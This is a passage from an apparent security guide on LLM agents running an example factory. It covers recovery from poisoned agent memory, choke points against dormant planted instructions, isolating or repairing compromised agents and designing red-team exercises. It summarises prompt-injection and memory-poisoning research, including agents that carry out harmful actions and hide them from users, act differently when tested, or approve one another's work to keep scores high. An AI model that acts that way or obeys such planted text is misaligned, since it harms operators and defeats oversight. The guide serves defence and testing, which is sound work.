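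| Where the cause remains | How it returns | What the plant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier documents folder | The agent reads the bulletin again | Quarantine the bulletin and any copies |
| Long-term memory | The software loads old notes into the next task | Remove the notes or restore an earlier version |
| Shared log | Another agent's entry repeats the instruction | Correct the log before reconnecting anyone |
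| Another agent | It sends the instruction back | Check or isolate everyone who received it |
| Backup | The restored copy already contains it | Choose a version from before the compromise |

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes how the second route works. After each task, the software updates the agent's memory using a record of that task. Before the next task, it retrieves whatever looks relevant from memory. One altered tool result can therefore pass from the record into memory and then into later tasks without further effort by the attacker.

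Deleting the original note may not be enough either. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), poisoned content can reappear from summaries, search indexes and copies after an apparent clean-up.

Wiping the whole memory would remove the instruction along with everything the agent has learned about the pumps. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of less drastic methods. It put 30 malicious entries of five kinds into an agent's memory, applied a recovery procedure and computed a score:

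score = harmonic mean (share of malicious entries removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to their return

The harmonic mean is low when either share is low, so wiping everything and doing nothing both score zero. The best of seven procedures deleted every entry from an untrusted source, which removed four of the five kinds and scored 0.64. The fifth kind is an instruction embedded in an otherwise true note from a trusted source. No automatic method short of destroying the store removed any of these, because deleting the instruction also deletes the fact. At the example plant, this might be an engineer's note on a pump replacement with a false oil limit in the middle. *memorywire* sets such notes aside for a person to review. Its developers ran the test on their own software, with a small sample of 30 entries.

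The result still supports recording where each memory came from. The plant could then delete any memories from the pump supplier since the bulletin arrived and keep the engineers' notes. Without such records, it could try a method like *MemAudit* (2026), which estimates how much each memory contributed to the harmful behaviour, looks for entries that fit badly with the rest, and ranks suspicious entries for removal. The method substantially reduced attacks in two test settings, but it can start only after someone observes the harm.

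OWASP recommends regular snapshots of an agent's memory so that staff can roll the agent back. If the plant restored Sunday's snapshot, it would lose one morning of notes. If the instruction had entered the memory three weeks earlier, the plant would lose three weeks of notes, unless it replayed the later entries that came from trusted sources.

### Choke points for a dormant instruction

Matsuoka's August 2026 analysis covers many agents holding the same dormant instruction until a later message triggers it. This case is harder than an instruction that acts immediately, which at least raises an alarm. Large-scale damage then requires six conditions together: the instruction gets in, it survives, it meets its trigger, the agent has the authority to act, a valuable target is within reach, and the operator fails to contain the damage and recover. Removing any one condition prevents the large-scale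 damage, but not necessarily the first harmful act.

The first three conditions are hard to rule out, because that means judging the content of models, memories and documents. Matsuoka therefore looks for choke points that work even if nobody understands the instruction:

- configuration that agents cannot change, and persistent memory that staff can quarantine and rebuild;
- no automatic forwarding or synchronisation between agents;
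- revoked credentials, divided networks and isolated machines;
- no outgoing connections;
- backups that the agents cannot reach.

Access to backups matters most for recovery. If the maintenance agent's account could delete or alter backups, an attacker could destroy the good versions before triggering any alarm. The plant should manage backups from a separate account and keep one copy offline.

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of such an attack. Level A is a controlled experiment, such as the self-spreading attack AgentWorm; level B is a weakness observed in a real product, such as EchoLeak; level C is a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, such as the altered Amazon Q agent; and level D is conjecture. Even if every step had happened somewhere, that would not show that the whole chain had happened in a single incident, and Matsuoka found no such incident in public sources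 up to 5 August 2026. The six conditions come from a logical model, so they help a plant find gaps but do not measure how likely the attack is.

Choke points also help only if operators use them. In tests, a sandbox stopped AgentWorm's full infection chain, but none of the 82 public configurations that researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

### Repairing an agent or removing it

Yan and colleagues provide a rare comparison of two responses to the same detections by their graph detector, PropGuard. One version removed the parts of the agents' work that it judged harmful. The full version corrected the source of the trouble, for instance by cleaning a memory or rerunning a tool, and then had the affected agents redo their work.

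| Attack | Agents compromised: no defence | Cut out | Repaired | Tasks that withstood the attack: no defence | Cut out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 45.3% | 22.7% | 18.3% | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tool attacks | 48.3% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7% | 11.3% | 7.7% | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Most of the benefit came from finding the harmful parts and acting on them. Repair saved another 7 to 10 tasks in every 100. Judging by the percentages, each setting probably had about 60 tasks, so the largest gap may be only six tasks. A plant also cannot redo a morning of stopped production on line 1 the way agents can redo a quiz answer.

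Removing suspected agents can make attacks more successful. Yan and colleagues also tested AgentXposed, which expels any agent it flags as malicious. On mathematics problems, attacks succeeded against 36 to 43% of agents with AgentXposed and 23 to 27% with no defence. One plausible reason is that it expelled honest agents that would have corrected the others.

A plant can partially restrict an agent instead of removing it from service. OWASP's sixth playbook recommends temporarily downgrading a suspicious agent's permissions until someone reviews the anomaly. *INFA-Guard* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite an agent's replies, removing harmful content and keeping the useful parts. A simpler restriction for the maintenance agent is to send every stop request to the shift manager and every supplier question to an engineer. The agent could still mislead others with false reports, so partial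 restriction suits doubtful cases, and a confirmed compromise calls for full isolation.

### Isolating the wrong agent

If the plant isolates agents on suspicion, an attacker who knows this can get healthy agents disabled. A compromised quality agent might accuse the maintenance agent of giving false reasons, or an intruder might send strange requests under the maintenance agent's identity. If one accusation were enough to isolate an agent, a single rogue agent could remove the other five with five messages. ASD's ACSC warns that rogue agents can alter logs, so the logs may also point to the wrong agent.

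Waiting for proof is also expensive. Suppose that isolating a healthy maintenance agent costs $1,000 in staff time, and leaving a rogue one at work for another hour costs $8,000, or two needless stops. If *p* is the probability that the agent is rogue, isolating it is cheaper when:

*p* × $8,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000, so *p* > 11%

The plant should therefore act on fairly weak suspicion, but this means an attacker needs to raise only fairly weak suspicion to make it act. One convincing false alarm each working day would cost $5,000 a week and keep the agent permanently out of service.

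Partial restriction makes this attack much less profitable. If sending stop requests to the shift manager costs $100 and prevents the same two stops, it is worthwhile above about 1%. The plant can use it freely and demand better evidence for full isolation:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Another agent's accusation | Check the accused agent's recent actions against the sensors |
| One stop reason that the sensors contradict | The shift manager approves stops, and an engineer approves supplier questions |
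| Repeated contradictions, or a hidden instruction in the agent's record | Full isolation |

The engineer should base the decision to isolate an agent on records that agents cannot write to, such as the gate's log and the raw sensor data. The engineer should also check whether the suspicious requests came from the agent's own machine. If they didn't, someone may have stolen the agent's credential. Revoking the credential is right in both cases, but rebuilding the agent would not stop an attacker who is working from another machine.

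The plant must also decide who may lift a restriction. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, distinguishes a challenge, which a user or agent can pass to continue, from a containment, which withdraws some or all access. In some cases only the security team can lift a containment, perhaps after interviewing the people involved. At the example plant, no agent should be able to restore its own powers or another agent's.

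OWASP warns that blocked agents may return under another identity. This could happen even in a plant with a registry, because somebody could register a new key for the same rogue software. The plant could freeze new registrations until the incident is over, then compare each applicant's software, instructions and requests with those of the isolated agent.

### Running the plant without the agent

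CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, and to write incident plans that include ways to bypass or replace an AI system. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and advise training people to check an AI system's output against other sources, such as separate vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses.

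At the example plant, the controllers could stop a line at fixed vibration and temperature limits while an engineer looked for slower trends. Suppose the agent reviewed 40 sensors every hour. An engineer who needed two minutes per sensor would take 80 minutes, too long for hourly checks. One round per shift is realistic, and the plant would accept that it might notice a worn pump several hours later.

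A fallback that nobody has practised may fail when staff need it. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that operators practise manual operation and routinely test their backups, standby systems and fail-safes. The example plant could run one shift a month without the maintenance agent, which would also reveal tasks that had come to depend on it.

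Sometimes isolating one agent is not enough, because the intruder may have reached other systems. A July guide from ASD's ACSC (2026) and its partners on isolating vital operational technology recommends a graduated plan that begins with remote access and ends with complete isolation, a trigger for each step set in advance, and a printed copy in case the network is down. Operators should keep checking that the isolation holds. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, they should be able to work safely in isolation for weeks to months. This advice is for essential services such as power and water, so a maker of plastic housings could reasonably plan for a shorter period.

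A plant's network design determines how selectively it can respond. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a site with few internal barriers can only cut all its outside connections, while one with good barriers can cut off a single service or outside party. The example plant could block the pump supplier and keep its other suppliers connected.

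### Readmitting the agent

Matsuoka advises returning network and messaging access gradually, after staff have replaced the credentials, verified the rules that limit the agent and run trial tasks. For the rebuilt maintenance agent, the stages might be:

1. It works on a test copy of the plant's data, including documents with harmless planted instructions.
2. It reads live data and makes recommendations, which an engineer compares with the sensors.
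3. It requests stops, and the shift manager approves each one.
4. It stops lines by itself within a reduced allowance.
5. It sends questions to suppliers again, with an engineer's approval.

A few weeks without incident are weak evidence that the agent is healthy. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of its stop requests are false, the plant would need 29 correct requests in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At two genuine stops a week, this would take more than 14 weeks. Replaying old faults from the historian on the test copy would provide the 29 cases in a day, but it might not trigger a dormant instruction. The limits at the gate therefore have to stay in place even after the agent has passed every stage.

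## Red-team exercises

Replaying old pump faults shows whether the rebuilt maintenance agent can do its job, but not whether it can withstand someone trying to make it fail. A red team tests this by attacking the system as a real intruder would. OWASP's T13 recommends regular red-teaming but does not describe an exercise.

### Red-teaming and other tests

A plant may already run tests that sound similar but answer different questions.

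| Test | What testers do at the example plant | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give the maintenance agent a fixed collection of malicious documents | How it compares with other agents on those documents |
| Penetration test | Look for a technical route from the agents' server to a controller | Which barriers have gaps |
| Safety test | Feed the safety system a temperature above its limit and time the trip | Whether the equipment prevents harm, whatever caused the fault |
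| Red-team exercise | Pursue a goal, such as stopping both lines, and change approach when something blocks them | How much damage a persistent attacker could do before staff stop it |

The first three could miss the pump attack. The agent used only permissions it already had, so a penetration test might find no gap, and the stops did not trigger the safety system. A benchmark would reveal the weakness only if its collection included a similar document.

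Benchmarks also go out of date because their attacks stay the same while attackers learn. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that benchmarks therefore create a false sense of security. Zou works for Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions and so benefits from this conclusion, but US government tests support it.

### Large exercises since 2025

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The paper describes tests of an agent that ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet known to resist hijacking well. The agent did simulated office work in the AgentDojo benchmark, where the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the office tasks and tried them on others they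 had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat, although the team had developed them for office work.

CAISI also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. An intruder in a supplier's systems could similarly make many attempts on the example plant by sending many documents. The average also covered very different tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. A plant should therefore report a separate result for each kind of harm, or a needless question to a supplier will count as much as a leaked process setting.

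A much larger exercise ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on Gray Swan's public platform, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings. The agents ran on 22 models. Automated judges scored each attack, and human experts decided appeals. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

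Attacks hidden in outside material had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are per user session. The overall rate per attempt was about 3.4%, so a plant comparing two exercises needs to check whether each one counted sessions or attempts.

The main successor exercise took place in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. All the attacks came through outside material such as emails, code files and web pages. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

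These rates are much lower than those of the earlier competition, but the definition of success was stricter. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it in its final answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 carried it out in about 2% of attempts. A plant loses the same production from a needless stop whether or not the agent reports it, so the relevant figures are the higher ones, which include harmful actions the agent didn't hide.

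The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages an outsider usually lacks. But they had only one turn to succeed, whereas the intruder at the example plant had two days. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always more robust. A plant therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

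Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws in the software that surrounds models in real products. In October, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes, the company's largest so far. Both sources are announcements and give no results.

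### Exercises on industrial systems

The public competitions mostly involved office work, shopping, finance, healthcare and programming. An exercise by the security company Frenos was closer to a factory setting. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. In 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Others did far worse, and one open-weight model succeeded in only 5.2% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models.

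The models only had to produce plans, but in Booz Allen's laboratory they moved real equipment. Neither exercise tested a plant's own agents, and there seems to be no published red-team exercise on language-model agents that run a factory. The tests of multi-CaMeL used industrial maintenance tasks, but with attacks prepared in advance rather than a red team that adapted its attacks.

A plant that wants this evidence will have to produce it itself, and testing on live equipment is risky. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt operations, as Sabin points out.

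### An exercise for the example plant

Before the exercise begins, the plant manager signs a document authorizing it and listing the testers, the dates, the systems they may attack and the methods they may use. The document excludes the live safety system and every system that belongs to a supplier. If an outside company hosts an agent or its model, the plant needs that company's permission too.

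The document also lists the events that end a run immediately:

- a test message leaves the test network;
- a test command reaches a live controller;
- the real plant has a fault that needs the same staff;
- an agent does something that the testers cannot explain.

Anyone involved may stop the exercise, but only its leader may restart it.

The next decision is where to run it. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing and moving to more realistic systems later. At the example plant, this gives three stages:

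1. **Simulated plant.** Copies of the six agents, the policy gate and the MES work with software that imitates the two lines and their controllers. The testers can repeat an attack many times and reset everything afterwards.
2. **Real controllers without live machinery.** The plant connects spare controllers to a simulator that supplies sensor readings and receives the commands. Engineers call this "hardware in the loop". It can reveal errors in the first simulation, such as a stopping sequence that takes longer than expected.
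3. **Live plant.** Staff practise the response but send no hostile input. For example, they revoke the maintenance agent's credentials on a quiet shift and time the handover of its duties.

The agencies also advise operators not to expose production data in test systems, so the testers should use invented process settings. These are also easier to recognise if they appear in an outgoing message.

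In the first two stages, the maintenance agent is already under the testers' control when the exercise begins. They write its instructions and can change them during the run. This saves them from spending most of the exercise trying to hijack one particular model, and it covers any way in, including a stolen credential. The drawback is that the exercise cannot show how easily an attacker would gain control in the first place. A separate hijacking test has to measure that, because the expected loss depends on both:

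expected loss = expected number of compromises × average loss per compromise

The testers have three goals. They try to stop as much production as possible over two days, to get the invented settings for one product to an outside address, and to make a second agent act outside its purpose. The plant sets its own targets in advance, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a poor result was good enough. The targets in this table are only examples:

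| Measure | How the plant counts it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Production lost | Minutes that each line stands still, beyond those in a run without an attack | 180 a day |
| Data released | Invented settings that reach the outside address, including any that the agent paraphrased | None |
| Time to detection | From the first hostile action until a person recognises it as suspicious | 30 minutes |
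| Time to containment | From detection until the agent can no longer act | 10 minutes |
| Time to recovery | From detection until both lines run again and someone has taken over the agent's duties | 4 hours |
| Healthy agents isolated | Number in all runs, with or without an attack | None |

Suppose the compromised agent stops line 1 at 9:00. The vibration check raises an alert at 9:05. An engineer reads it at 9:40 and revokes the agent's credentials at 9:45. Staff finish inspecting the line and restart it at 11:00. The time to detection is 40 minutes rather than 5, because nobody read the alert until 9:40. The plant loses 120 minutes of production, although the gate allowed a stop of only 30 minutes. The exercise would have exposed the unread alert and the slow inspection, which a test of the model could not find.

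Some runs should contain no attack, and the staff who respond should not know which. Otherwise a team could get an excellent detection time by isolating every agent at the first alert. The testers should also repeat some attacks with the gate switched off in the simulation. If the plant loses the same amount of production either way, the gate's rules are not helping against that attack.

### What a clean result shows

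Suppose the separate hijacking test gives the maintenance agent 300 malicious documents and the agent follows none of them. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of no success in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

For a large number of trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by that number. The last column of the table assumes that the true rate equals the bound and that an attacker sends 100 documents:

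| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound | Chance that at least one of 100 documents works |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A clean result in 300 trials is therefore compatible with an attacker who would probably succeed within 100 attempts.

The trials may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Willison reported 720 failed attempts on Anthropic's models, which would put the bound at about 0.4% if they were independent, but they came from only 72 scenarios. If every attempt within a scenario would have ended the same way, there were only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%.

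More importantly, the calculation applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the tested ones. An adaptive attacker writes new documents, observes the results and tries again. An operator who relied on the 11% figure from CAISI's hijacking tests would have underestimated a determined attacker's success rate by a factor of seven, and more trials with the old attack would not have corrected the error.

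The testers' skill matters as much as the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single participant. The most widely effective family worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, and an exercise without such a participant could easily have missed it.

A small exercise can miss the remaining vulnerabilities in a well-tested model. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 times. If a plant made 300 independent attempts with the same success rate, it would have a 22% chance of seeing none succeed.

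ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a clean result is even weaker evidence when the agent can easily tell it is being tested.

The policy gate applies fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same request in the same state, so sending a forbidden request 300 times reveals almost nothing more than sending it once. The testers should instead try edge cases for each rule, such as a stop of 31 minutes, two requests in the same second or a stop that begins just before a shift ends.

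### How often is "regular"?

A fixed exercise schedule is easy to plan and audit, but it doesn't account for changes at the plant. If the example plant runs an exercise once a year and gives an agent a new tool at a random time, the tool will be in use for six months on average before anyone tests it. Testing after every change avoids this delay, but if the plant makes 12 changes a year and a full exercise takes a week, staff would spend 12 weeks a year on exercises.

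The plant could instead match the test to the change:

| Change | Test before it goes live |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Old attacks that once worked, and new ones written for this model |
| New tool or source of documents | An exercise that starts with the affected agent already compromised |
| Wider permission or higher limit | The same exercise, plus the edges of the changed rule |
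| New route for messages between agents | A test of whether false reports or instructions spread along it |

A plant that changes its model should test the new one with new attacks, because a better score on the old ones can be misleading. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested was much more robust than its predecessor against known attacks, but new attacks still worked on it. Switching to a cheaper model may be riskier. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and the attacks succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A plant should therefore save the attacks that worked on its most robust model, since those are the most likely to work on a replacement.

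It should also run each saved attack several times. Many attacks in the competition did not work reliably when the researchers repeated them on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single retest has a 50% chance of making an unfixed problem look fixed. The chance that the attack fails in all of five independent retests is about 3%.

ASD's ACSC gives some support for testing whenever the system changes, since its guide advises evaluating agents under different tools, models and levels of access. It also recommends regular red-team exercises. Scheduled tests are still needed because attackers improve even when nothing at the plant changes, and a vendor may replace a rented model without telling its customers. Dziemian and colleagues planned to update their competition quarterly, and the 2026 rounds came more often. Few factories could run exercises at that rate. For the example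 plant, a reasonable minimum seems to be a full exercise every year, smaller tests after each change, and quarterly tests using newly published attacks.

### What a checklist can miss

The testers also have to decide what to look for. They can start with a published list of threats, but these lists are incomplete. In March 2026, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty compared 16 security frameworks with 193 threats in nine categories in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scoring each framework's coverage of every threat on a three-point scale. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3%. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

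OWASP's 65.3% may be its average score divided by the maximum score. Nguyen and colleagues say that no framework covers a majority of any category, so the figure probably does not mean that OWASP covers two-thirds of the threats. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, an average of 1.96 would give 65.3%, and a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%.

The list of threats is open to question because a generative AI model drafted about 1,700 candidates and a single specialist did the first review. The comparison also counts threats without weighing how much harm each could do. It is better evidence of where frameworks have gaps than of which framework is best.

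The two weakest categories were non-determinism, meaning that an agent may act differently in identical situations, and data leakage. An exercise that tests each threat only once would handle non-determinism badly, because an agent that refuses a request once may agree the next time. If a checklist gives little space to leakage, testers might concentrate on production stops and never check whether fault reports reveal process settings.

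One threat in the catalogue applies to the example plant. If a system approves requests automatically after a delay, an attacker can time a request for when nobody is available to review it. The plant's gate could approve a held stop request this way. Nguyen and colleagues recommend refusing requests that time out, which would protect production but could ruin a pump if the stop was needed. The exercise should therefore include periods when the shift manager is busy elsewhere, and measure how much production the plant loses through automatic approval.

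Checklists also tend to describe what one attacker does to one agent. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, a proposal by Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, lists group failures that OWASP's multi-agent guide covers only partly or not at all. Even without an attacker, a goal can drift as agents pass it along, a planner can override another agent's objections, and agents can approve one another's work to keep their scores high.

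The proposal suggests injecting faults such as delayed or corrupted messages, turning some agents into attackers and measuring how far false information spreads, and checking how well the group still works together. At the example plant, the testers could try four versions in the simulation:

| Test | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Delay or drop some of the coordinator's messages | Jobs that agents schedule twice or not at all |
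| Goal drift | Give the coordinator an order with a condition, such as finishing a pump inspection first | How often the last agent still follows the condition |
| Overruled objections | Have the coordinator insist on releasing a batch that the quality agent wants to hold | How often the objection reaches the shift manager |
| Mutual approval | Reward the voting agents for the number of requests they agree on | Approved stops that the sensor readings contradict |

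Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt report no results from such tests on a factory, and the fault-injection work they cite was still in progress. But the tests take few resources to run on a simulated plant, and the first two need no skilled attacker. Staff could repeat them after every change to how the plant's agents exchange messages, and reserve the specialists' time for the yearly exercise.
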